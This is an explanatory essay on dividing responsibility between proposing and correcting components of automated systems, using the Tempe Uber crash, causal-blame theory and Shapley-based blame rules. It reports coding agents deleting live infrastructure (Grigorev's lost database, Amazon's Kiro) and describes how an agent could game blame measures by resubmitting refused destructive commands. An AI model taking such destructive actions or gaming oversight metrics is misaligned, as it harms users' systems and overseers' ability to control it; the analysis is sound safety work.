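# Assigning responsibility in agents split into proposing and correcting components

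## Systems in which one part proposes and another corrects

Many automated systems divide the choice of actions between a proposer and a corrector. The proposer suggests an action, a subgoal or a plan, and the corrector can approve, change or replace it before or during execution. The proposer is usually a program that has learned its behaviour from data, while the corrector may be a program or a person. Engineers like this arrangement because learned behaviour is hard to guarantee and a separate check can be much simpler than the proposer. After a failure, however, it is difficult to decide which part to repair because both contributed to the result.

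A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 shows the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such systems. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

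The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The driving software then relabelled her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for a full second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms, leaving the operator to handle the emergency. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down towards the centre console for five of the last six seconds, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

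The investigators' evidence supports at least three answers to the question of which part Uber should have fixed. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. In a simulation, a later version of Uber's software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software drove, avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her walk and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo ran these simulations themselves, and Volvo's assumed ideal sensors, so the figures deserve some discount. Even so, fixing either the software that proposed the car's actions or the safeguards meant to correct it would probably have saved her life.

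### Notation and a few terms

Write s for the situation, p for what the proposer puts forward in it, C for the corrector and a for the executed action, meaning what the system does in the world after any correction. Then

a = C(s, p).

If the corrector lets the proposal p through, the executed action a equals p. An override occurs when the corrector changes the proposal, so that a differs from p. In Tempe, the proposal was in effect to carry on, and the executed action was the same for almost the whole approach.

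*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for robots, in different notation. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a more general formula, in which the executed action can depend on chance and on the proposer's whole policy. This covers a supervisor who inspects the inside of a neural network before letting it act. It also covers a robot with a damaged motor, which makes the executed action a differ from the proposed action p. The damaged motor produces no overrides in the sense used here, because it doesn't correct anything.

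The letter s stands for the situation as it is, but neither part necessarily observes all of it. Uber's software had radar and lidar but kept losing its track of Herzberg. The operator was looking elsewhere, although the street lighting was good enough that, four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away.

The proposer is usually learned, so describing it requires some terms from machine learning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each situation. A reward is a number that the learner receives after each step, and designers set it high for results they want. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third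 as much as the same reward now. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to raise its expected return. Many proposers learn in other ways, such as by imitating recorded demonstrations, but they still learn a policy.

A corrector complicates these definitions. Langlois and Everitt describe simple constraints that forbid certain actions and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a policy turns left 60% of the time, goes straight 30% and turns right 10%, and a constraint forbids left. The robot will then go straight 75% of the time and turn right 25%. They call the first set of probabilities the virtual policy and the second the empirical policy. Only the empirical policy affects the world, and therefore the reward. A proposer that keeps favouring left may still earn good rewards, and whether training removes this preference depends on the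 learning algorithm.

### Three forms of the arrangement

The cleanest form is a learned robot policy behind a safety filter, an automatic corrector that changes only those proposals it judges unsafe. (Some of the literature says "shield".) The robots in question increasingly run vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Huang and colleagues' filter relies on a function h that measures how far the robot is from the nearest forbidden configuration: positive when the robot is clear, zero at the limit. At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

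choose the action a closest to p, subject to (rate of change of h under a) + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The constraint lets the margin shrink quickly far from an obstacle, slowly close to it, and not at all at the limit. If p already satisfies the constraint, the closest permitted action is p itself, so the correcting component leaves it unchanged.

Designers differ on what should happen when a proposal fails the safety test. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) makes the smallest change that restores safety, and stops the robot if no safe action exists. The one in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) switches control to a second policy trained to maximise safety. The filter in Bolla's *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) simulates the policy's first choice. If that breaks a safety rule, the filter simulates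 fifteen more candidates from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. This works only if the policy can generate a safe candidate. On one benchmark, none of 64 candidates was safe at 43% of the decisions where the first choice was unsafe, so Bolla's filter also includes two predefined evasive motions.

In the second form, the proposer is a language model that writes a plan, and an executor carries it out and repairs it along the way. A step in the plan might be "find the year the company was founded". The executor has to pick a search engine, word the query, open pages, and try something else when a page fails to load. Here p and a are written in different vocabularies, and the executor overrides the plan when it drops a step or replaces one that looks wrong, but not when it only fills in detail. The line between filling in and overriding is a matter of judgement, which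 is one reason these systems are harder to analyse than a robot arm.

The parts may not be separate programs either. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three language-model systems. One of these, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that edits code, but they treat its planning and its tool use as distinct components. In another, Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialist agents and makes a new plan when, for example, a web search stalls, so the same component first proposes and later corrects. Depending on the system, Chen and colleagues traced 18% to 29% of failures to planners and orchestrators, and about half or more to the agents that browsed or edited code.

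In the third form, the corrector is a person. The Tempe operator is one example, and a far more common one now is a programmer who approves or stops a coding agent's commands. A person has knowledge that no filter has, but their attention wanders when the machine is usually right.

The roles are reversed in automatic emergency braking, where the human driver proposes and the car corrects by braking if the driver ignores its warning. The Tempe car had both arrangements. When the operator drove by hand, she was the proposer and Volvo's braking system could correct her. When she engaged Uber's software, she became the corrector and Volvo's system switched off. The companies arranged this because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between simultaneous braking commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out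 with Volvo which command should take priority, so that both the operator and Volvo's system could correct Uber's software.

### Four cases that can look alike

Set aside for a moment how good the correction is, and there are four things that can happen to a proposal.

| | Corrector passes it | Corrector changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposal | Sound pass | Needless override |
| Bad proposal | Missed correction | Rescue, provided the replacement is better |

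*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes a February 2026 project with examples of three of the four boxes. Grigorev was using Claude Code, a coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file recording what exists. The agent advised keeping the new site apart from the infrastructure of an existing course platform. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, and now says the choice added risk. This was a needless override. Later the agent started to create many resources that already existed, because the record file was still on an old computer. Grigorev noticed and cancelled the command, which was a rescue, though some duplicates had already been created. The agent then proposed to clean up the duplicates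 with a command that destroys everything in Terraform's record. "That looked logical", Grigorev writes, and let it run. But the agent had meanwhile unpacked the old record file, which listed the live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division recovered the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

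Grigorev could reconstruct all this because he was there. Someone who sees only outcomes usually can't. A good outcome could belong in any box in the table, since a needless override may do no harm and a bad proposal may pass and still turn out well by chance. If the log also contains p and a, comparing them identifies the column. It doesn't identify the row, because once a corrector has changed a proposal, nobody sees what the proposal would have done.

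Simulation avoids this problem. Bolla ran each test episode with and without the filter, using the same task, layout and random noise. On LIBERO-10, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0% over 200 pairs. The filter made 50 unsafe episodes safe and 3 safe ones unsafe; the rates imply that 138 were safe either way and 9 were unsafe either way. An observer with only the filtered runs would have seen 188 safe episodes and 12 unsafe ones, but could not have identified the 50 that the filter made safe or the 3 that it made unsafe. The filter departed from the policy's first choice in only 4.9% of decisions. It looked ahead using an exact copy of the simulated world, an advantage that real deployments lack.

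"Good" and "bad" also depend on the standard used. In the same experiment, safety rose but task success fell from 88% to 83%, so some overrides that were right by the safety rules probably caused the robot to fail its task. Huang and colleagues describe how this can happen when a filter steers the arm around an obstacle and into a position that the policy's training didn't cover, where its proposals become unreliable. Those later bad proposals might never have occurred without the correction, even though the correction was sound.

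### Cause, repair and blame

People who ask which part was responsible may be asking any of three things, and the answers can come apart.

People asking who is responsible for a failure may want to know how far each part's behaviour made a difference to the outcome, which is causal responsibility. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing where she did, and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. That ranking is hard to derive from the difference each factor made, because better software or working emergency brakes would probably also have prevented the death. Theories of causation disagree about such cases. The operator seems to rank first because of her role responsibility, the duties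 she had been given, which included watching the road. Chen and colleagues use the same idea in their rule for language-model agents. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose task is to check facts lets it through, they assign the failure to the checker, because they consider the run recoverable until then.

People assigning responsibility may also want to know which part to change. For learned parts, this is the problem of credit assignment, which means deciding during training how much to reinforce each part's behaviour for a shared result. The best part to change may not be the one that caused the failure. In Huang and colleagues' robots, the filter's interventions triggered the failure, but the remedy was to retrain the policy on demonstrations that reach the same goal by varied paths. With the filter still enforcing safety, the retrained robots completed their tasks safely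 in up to 90% of trials, compared with 0% for the ordinary policies. Uber changed nearly every part of its system. It removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, switched Volvo's braking back on, put a second person in the car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away.

Only people and organisations can be made to answer for the harm. The NTSB does not decide which of them should, because by regulation its investigations do not determine liability. Newsday (2023) reported that in the criminal case the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, and that prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the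 car without a second employee.

Public arguments about AI failures often treat these questions as one. Grigorev calls the lost database "my fault", while Fortune (2026) gave the root cause of the same event as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Both can be true, because one is about who answers for the failure and the other is about what triggered it. A dispute over an outage at Amazon in December 2025 is somewhat similar. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. But the proposer and the check on it can both fail, as when an agent proposes a destructive action and a badly set permission lets it through. Amazon's remedies include mandatory peer review for access to live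 systems, which adds a human corrector.

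## What it means for one part to be responsible

A part can be responsible in three senses. Role responsibility concerns its duties, and causal responsibility concerns the difference it made. Blame, in the technical sense computer scientists use, also depends on what the part knew or should have known when it acted. The three often coincide. For example, a reviewer who approves an obviously destructive command without reading it has neglected a duty, made a difference to the outcome, and should have known the command was destructive.

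*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) gives a traffic example in which role responsibility and causal responsibility fall on different people. Two drivers, one heading north and the other east, are both below the speed limit when the eastbound driver runs a stop sign and they collide. In this example, the eastbound driver could have done nothing to avoid the collision, while the northbound driver would probably have avoided it by speeding. The eastbound driver has role responsibility for breaking a traffic rule, but the northbound driver has causal responsibility because only a change in that driver's behaviour would have helped.

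Blame also depends on what the drivers believed. The northbound driver presumably expected the other car to stop, so had no reason to speed and deserves almost no blame. If the eastbound driver thought stopping would keep the junction safe but drove on anyway, that driver deserves most of the blame, even though stopping would have changed nothing.

A corrector can make a difference to a harm without failing in its duty. Suppose a robot spills acid, and its safety filter's only duty is to prevent collisions. The filter might have prevented the spill by overriding a movement, but that movement broke none of its rules. A part's specification or job description usually lists its duties. Working out whether the part made a difference is harder, and most of the theory is about that.

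### The but-for test

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which covers negligence. Under this test, an act caused an injury if and only if the injury would not have happened without the act. Three invented cases show how well the test works for a proposer and a corrector.

In the first case, the missed check, a coding agent proposes a command that will delete a live database, and a reviewer approves it without reading it. The database would have survived if the agent had proposed a better command or if the reviewer had refused this one. Both parts therefore pass the test, which seems right, but the test provides no way to rank them.

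In the double error, a user asks a language-model agent for a company's revenue in 2023. The planner writes a plan to look up 2022. The executor, which never sees the user's question, opens the 2022 accounts and copies the profit instead of the revenue. If only the planner's mistake had been corrected, the answer would still have been a profit figure, and if only the executor's had been corrected, it would still have been for the wrong year. The but-for test therefore gives the absurd result that neither mistake caused the wrong answer.

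In the third case, the fatal swerve, a car's learned driving policy proposes to keep driving towards a wall. The safety filter rejects this and steers into oncoming traffic, and the passenger dies. If the policy had proposed braking, the filter would have let it brake and the passenger would have lived. If the filter had accepted the original proposal, the car would have hit the wall and the passenger would still have died. So the policy caused the death and the filter did not, even though the filter chose the movement that killed the passenger.

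The filter is a but-for cause if the harm is described as "death in a head-on collision", because without the filter the passenger would have died in a different crash. But describing harms this specifically makes almost anything that affected the manner of a death a cause of it.

A better reply is that "without this" is ambiguous. It could mean without any override, or with a better one. On the second reading, if the filter could have braked, it passes the test along with the policy, because braking would have saved the passenger. The first comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to install the filter, and it shows that the filter made things no worse in this crash. The second is useful to an engineer repairing the filter.

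### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" to deal with such cases. It starts from a model: a list of variables and equations that fix how each depends on the others. Let P = 1 if the proposer errs, C = 1 if the corrector errs, and H = 1 if harm results. Then

missed check: H = min(P, C)

double error: H = max(P, C).

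In the missed check, harm requires both errors, while in the double error either one is enough. Halpern illustrates the same two equations with a forest fire, where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. It takes both to set wet wood on fire, but either one can ignite dry wood. The equations work like assignments in a computer program, so setting P to 0 can change H, but changing H from outside does not change P.

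Roughly, an event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. There is some way of setting other variables, called a contingency, under which the harm depends on the event. Under that contingency, changing the event prevents the harm. Leaving the event as it was still produces the harm, even if we put any of the variables on the path between them back to their actual values.
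3. The event contains nothing superfluous. (Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.)

This is the but-for test, except that we may also suppose something else had been different. If the executor had copied the right line in the double error, the answer would have depended on the planner's choice of year, so the planner's error is a cause. The executor's error is a cause by the same reasoning.

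The clause about actual values deals with a problem called preemption, in which one potential cause produces the effect before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it anyway, so the but-for test doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause. The definition does, because the shattering depends on her throw if Billy doesn't throw. It doesn't count Billy's throw, because the shattering depends on his throw only if we imagine that Suzy didn't throw. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and if we keep that fact while still imagining that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle stays intact even when Billy throws.

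This only works if the model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hit. Without it, both throws count as causes. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage because people can argue openly about which model better describes the world. The dependence is also a good reason to log both the proposal and the executed action in an agent with a proposer and a corrector. If the log shows only that both parts erred, a reader can't tell whether the harm came through the proposal or the replacement.

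The choice of variables can also limit which parts can be found responsible. Halpern's model has endogenous variables, which the equations determine, and exogenous ones, which stand for background conditions. Only endogenous variables can be causes. Oxygen is normally a background condition for a forest fire, though an analyst might want to include it in the model for a fire on Mount Everest. Similarly, an analyst who treats the safety filter as background cannot identify it as a cause.

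In a more detailed model of the fatal swerve, the filter swerves only when the proposal is fatal. The car hits the wall if the proposal is fatal and the filter doesn't swerve, and it hits oncoming traffic if the filter swerves. Either crash kills the passenger. The proposal is a cause because it passes the plain but-for test. The swerve is also a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the wall, the passenger would have lived if the filter had not swerved. The definition therefore includes the filter, which the but-for test missed, as well as the driving policy.

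Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of degree. If a part's behaviour is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

1 / (1 + N),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the part decisive. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each supporter was decisive, so N = 0 and the degree is 1. If the winner gets all 11, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, and each voter's degree is 1/6.

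| Case | But-for causes | Actual causes | Proposer's degree | Corrector's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed check | Both | Both | 1 | 1 |
| Double error | Neither | Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fatal swerve, where the alternative is no override | Proposer | Both | 1 | 1 or 1/2 |

The filter's degree of responsibility for the fatal swerve depends on which hypothetical situations we allow. Holding fixed that the car did not hit the wall changes nothing about what happened, so N = 0 and the degree is 1. But this requires imagining a car that drives at a wall without hitting it. Chockler and Halpern point out the same problem with Billy's accurate throw, and they let the analyst rule out unreasonable combinations. If we rule this one out, the filter is decisive only if we imagine that the proposal was safe and the filter swerved anyway. That is one change, so the degree is 1/2.

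These numbers measure redundancy, meaning how many other things would have had to change before the part could make a difference to the outcome. This makes them poor measures of how badly a part behaved. The planner's error in the double error has a degree of only 1/2 because the executor also erred; with a competent executor, the same error would have had a degree of 1. The degrees are also not shares of a whole, since the two in the missed check add up to 2.

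However, redundancy is worth measuring when things go well. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to check fault tolerance, since a good outcome would not have happened without a component whose degree is 1. Suppose a proposer makes a safe proposal, and a working corrector would have fixed an unsafe one. Each has degree 1/2 for the safe outcome. If the corrector silently stops working, the proposer's degree rises to 1, even though the results look the same.

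Blame, for Chockler and Halpern, is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected to bear. They list the situations that the agent thought possible before acting and average the degree of responsibility over them, weighted by probability:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in it).

In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. Similarly, suppose a reviewer thinks a command has a 5% chance of being destructive, and the reviewer's approval would be decisive if it were. The reviewer then has blame 0.05 for approving it.

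That seems far too lenient if the reviewer could have found out by reading the command. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow blame to be calculated from the beliefs that an agent ought to have had. Their example is a doctor who gives a drug without knowing that it harms people with high blood pressure. The blame is 0 if calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if calculated from those of a doctor who had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. In the case of Grigorev's lost database, the command likewise looked harmless to someone who believed that Terraform's record held only duplicates, but checking the record would have corrected that belief. Which beliefs to use depends on the agent's duties, and therefore on its role responsibility. Chockler and Halpern don't offer this as an account of moral blame, which would also have to consider intentions and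 the alternatives open to the agent.

### When one part reacts to the other

A corrector usually sees the proposal before it acts, so a different proposal would have led to a different correction. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the existing definitions handle such reactions badly. (The process in the title is a standard model of several agents who act over time, each with only part of the picture.)

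In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin who is watching puts poison in the wine, and the victim dies. The latest version of the Halpern-Pearl definition lets the analyst hold other actions fixed, but only as they actually happened. If we hold fixed that the poison is in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice of the water counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have responded to an antidote in the wine by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

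In their own definition, each agent has an information state, which is the information it uses to choose an action. They start with a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information state in the imagined alternative. Otherwise, it is part of the contingency. The bodyguard is excluded because changing the assassin's action alone was enough to save the victim.

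This definition gives the same answers as the but-for test for the fatal swerve. If the filter could only pass the proposal or swerve, the driving policy alone caused the death. If the filter could also have braked, the policy and the filter both caused it. The original Halpern-Pearl definition counts the filter as a cause in either case. I don't think the example settles which definition is right, but it shows that an investigator needs to know which actions the corrector could have taken, as well as the one it took.

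Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing the bodyguard put an antidote in it. The victim survives, and under the Halpern-Pearl definition the antidote is a cause of the survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. A proposer that takes risks only because a filter checks its proposals creates the same situation. The filter would be credited with many rescues from dangers that would not have existed without it.

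Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that an agent can game Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility by having a backup plan. Suppose an assassin poisons the water and would have done so again later if the first attempt had not happened. The victim's death depends on the first poisoning only if the later attempt is also ruled out, and this extra change lowers the assassin's degree from 1 to 1/2. A coding agent's degree would fall in the same way if it would have resubmitted a destructive command after a refusal. The 2022 measure prevents this by not counting an agent's own backup actions in its favour.

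To see how often the definitions differ, they simulated a team version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. In games where a team took 12 actions, the Halpern-Pearl definition usually misclassified at least two of those actions, judged by the information-state standard, and the but-for test at least three. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors was 50% to 112%, depending on the measure, so a typical game would show less. Their method relied on an exhaustive search through alternative actions and full knowledge of the players' policies and every chance event, and nobody investigating a language-model agent has anything like that.

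### Sharing out a failure rate

So far the question has been who caused one failure. Engineers often want to divide a failure rate instead. Suppose that tests of a system give these risks of failure:

| | Corrector sound | Corrector faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer sound | 0% | 1% |
| Proposer faulty | 2% | 20% |

The system in use has both faults and fails 20% of the time. We can try to measure how much of this is due to each component by asking how much repairing it alone would reduce the risk. Repairing the proposer would cut the risk from 20% to 1%, a reduction of 19 points. Repairing the corrector would cut it to 2%, a reduction of 18 points. These reductions add up to 37 points, nearly twice the original risk.

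Most of the risk comes from the two faults in combination. The proposer's fault adds 2 points on its own and the corrector's adds 1. The remaining 17 points are an interaction effect, which can't be attributed to either part alone. Repairing either part removes all 17, so adding the reductions from the two repairs counts them twice.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, avoids the double counting. Imagine introducing the faults one at a time and charging each part for the increase that its fault brings. If the proposer's fault comes first, the proposer pays 2 points and the corrector 18. If the corrector's fault comes first, the corrector pays 1 and the proposer 19. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

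proposer: (2 + 19) / 2 = 10.5

corrector: (18 + 1) / 2 = 9.5.

The shares add up to 20. For n parts, write v(S) for the risk when exactly the parts in S are faulty. Part i's share is then the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of

[|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

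With two parts, the method gives each its separate effect plus half of the interaction: 2 + 8.5 and 1 + 8.5. The equal split is a convention, and the tests don't show that half of the 17 points comes from the proposer. The shares also don't predict what a repair would achieve. A manager with money for one repair should ignore them and compare the gains from each repair alone, 19 and 18 points, along with the costs. Once that repair is done, the other is worth only a point or two.

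The Shapley value is also the same in some cases where the degree of responsibility differs. If we compare each part with a sound version of itself, each part's Shapley value is one half in the missed check, the double error and the fatal swerve.

### What a blame rule cannot do

Is there some better rule that avoids these drawbacks? Triantafyllou and colleagues proved in 2021 that any rule must give something up. They consider agents who act together for a shared return, and they define the loss as the gap between the best return the agents could have achieved and the one they got. A blame rule assigns each agent a number. Four properties look desirable:

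- Efficiency: the numbers add up to the loss.
- Symmetry: agents who contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent whose improvement would never help, whichever others also improved, gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent switches to a policy that does at least as well, and the others stay the same, its blame does not rise.

No rule has all four. The proof needs only two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2, once, and share this reward:

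| | Second agent plays 0 | Second agent plays 1 | Second agent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| First agent plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First agent plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both agents play 0, they get nothing when they could have had 2. Either could have secured the 2 alone, so symmetry and efficiency require blame of 1 each. If the first agent plays 1 instead, the reward rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. The second agent then can't raise the reward, whatever it does, and it adds nothing if the first agent plays its best. By invariance the second agent gets no blame, so by efficiency the first gets all 1.1. The first agent did better, but its blame rose from 1 to 1.1, which violates performance monotonicity.

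The first agent resembles a proposer that used to make terrible proposals, which the corrector could have fixed, and now makes mediocre ones that the corrector can't. The system works better than before, but the proposer is now the only part at fault.

Each known rule gives up a different property. Taking a sound part to be the best available, the rules that Triantafyllou and colleagues study give these results for the 20% failure rate above:

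| Rule | Proposer | Corrector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution (the saving from repairing that part alone) | 19 | 18 | 37 |
| Shapley value | 10.5 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Average participation | 9.7 | 9.3 | 19 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 2 to 19 | 1 to 18 | 20 |

Marginal contribution never raises an agent's blame for improving, but it can assign more total blame than there is loss, or none at all. In one of their experiments, the team did better only if at least two of its four agents changed, and marginal contribution gave all four zero blame, as the but-for test does in the double error. The Shapley value is the only rule that combines efficiency and symmetry with a third property: an agent's blame depends only on what it adds to each group, and never falls when those additions grow. However, it can raise an agent's blame for improving.

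Average participation, their own compromise, calculates how much loss each group of agents could have avoided, splits that amount equally among the members who matter, and averages over the groups. It leaves some of the loss unassigned (one point in this example) and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much of the loss as it can without assigning any group more than that group could have avoided, which allows a wide range of assignments in this example.

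In another of their experiments, two agents steer one figure across an 8-by-8 grid with hazards. The first chooses the moves but sometimes misjudges how bad the hazards are. The second can replace a move with a good one, for a small penalty, and uses a model of the first agent to decide when to do so. Under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value, the second agent got the least blame when its model was accurate. A designer who trained a corrector to minimise its Shapley blame would give it an incentive to misjudge the proposer. For setting incentives, then, performance monotonicity seems more important than having the blame shares add up to the total, though the reverse is probably true for dividing a bill.

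In practice, an investigator must also estimate how each part behaves. In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, using a best guess in the Shapley formula typically overblamed an agent, and more so as the uncertainty grew. They offer a cautious version that assigns each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. This version never overblames anyone, but it leaves some blame unassigned, which they acknowledge weakens the incentive to behave well.

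### Outcomes that nobody could fully prevent

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley approach to cases where harm was possible whatever the parts did. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If they brake, car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop and car 2 has a 60% chance. They crash if neither stops, so even if both brake, the risk of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

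Suppose that neither brakes and they crash. To value a group of cars, Mu and Najib keep that group's behaviour as it was and let the others do their best to prevent the crash. With both cars' behaviour fixed, the risk is 1. With only car 1's fixed, car 2 brakes and the risk is 0.6. With only car 2's fixed, it is 0.2. With neither fixed, it is 0.12. The Shapley shares are

car 1: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

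car 2: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The cars' responsibilities add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is assigned to no one because it was unavoidable. Car 1 bears more responsibility because it had better brakes and so could have done more. Like car 2, a human corrector who gets an alert too late to do much bears less responsibility. The method is based on what a part could have prevented, whereas the entropy measures that some researchers apply to human operators are based on how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the person.

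The shares have the usual fairness properties of a Shapley value. They add up to the avoidable risk, equal contributors get equal shares, and a part that contributes nothing gets nothing. However, a part's responsibility can fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, even if the broader outcome was avoidable, contrary to what Mu and Najib state. Suppose an agent issues a bad command and a reviewer skips the check. For the outcome "a bad command ran unchecked", each has responsibility 1/2. The broader outcome "the reviewer skipped the check" includes every such case, but the agent has no influence over it, so its responsibility is 0. An investigator who uses this measure should therefore decide how to describe the failure before calculating responsibility.

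Mu and Najib also consider agents that care about their own responsibility. Each agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times its share of responsibility, where λ sets how much responsibility matters. This penalty could make a proposer cautious, but because it is based on a Shapley share, it can rise when the agent's behaviour improves, as in the two-agent game above.

### The last clear chance

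Courts once used a much simpler rule for two careless parties who acted one after the other. Under the common-law doctrine of contributory negligence, people whose own carelessness contributed to their injury could recover no damages. The last clear chance rule made an exception, allowing them to recover in full if the defendant carelessly failed to take the last clear opportunity to avoid the harm.

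Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Davies v. Mann*, an 1842 English case. The claimant had left a donkey on a public road with its front feet tied together, and the defendant's wagon ran it over. The claimant won because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care.

Some judges justified the rule by saying that the later carelessness replaced the earlier as the cause of the harm. That is hard to accept, since the donkey would also have lived if its owner had kept it off the road. A stronger argument is that the person who acts last can see the danger the other has created and can often remove it with little effort. The rule also softened a harsh doctrine under which a careless driver would have owed nothing to a slightly careless victim.

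In these systems the corrector acts last by design, so the rule would hold it responsible for nearly every missed check. Chen and colleagues similarly label a checker at fault for passing on an invented fact. The rule also handles the fatal swerve better than the but-for test, because a filter that could have braked had the last chance to save the passenger. It helps little with the double error, because the executor never saw the user's question and so had no clear chance to notice the wrong year.

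It can be hard to decide whether a chance was clear. In Tempe, the operator was the last person who could have prevented the crash, but Uber's software didn't alert her. A designer could give almost any human corrector the last clear chance on paper by putting them at the end of the process and calling them responsible.

The last clear chance rule declined once courts could divide damages by fault. Britain introduced this by statute in 1945, and most American states have since made the same change. When California's Supreme Court did so in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), it dropped last clear chance as a separate rule. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, keep contributory negligence and, with it, the last clear chance exception. Elsewhere, a court can assign each party a percentage of the fault, so it no longer needs to shift the whole loss from one careless party to the other.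 For the system with the 20% failure rate, the older rule would assign all 20 points to the corrector, although repairing the proposer alone would remove 19 of them.

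## Dividing credit between levels during training

A training algorithm has to divide credit between the proposing and correcting components after every practice run, often based only on whether the run succeeded. That single reward can train both components even though it doesn't show which one was responsible for the result.

Suppose a planner writes a good plan half the time, an executor carries out its plan properly 40% of the time, and a run succeeds only if both do well. One run in five then succeeds. Runs with a good plan succeed 40% of the time and runs with a bad plan never do, so an algorithm that reinforces whatever came before a success will gradually favour good plans and, for the same reason, good execution. But three-eighths of the failed runs had a good plan, and the algorithm discourages those plans along with the bad ones. These errors average out only over many runs.

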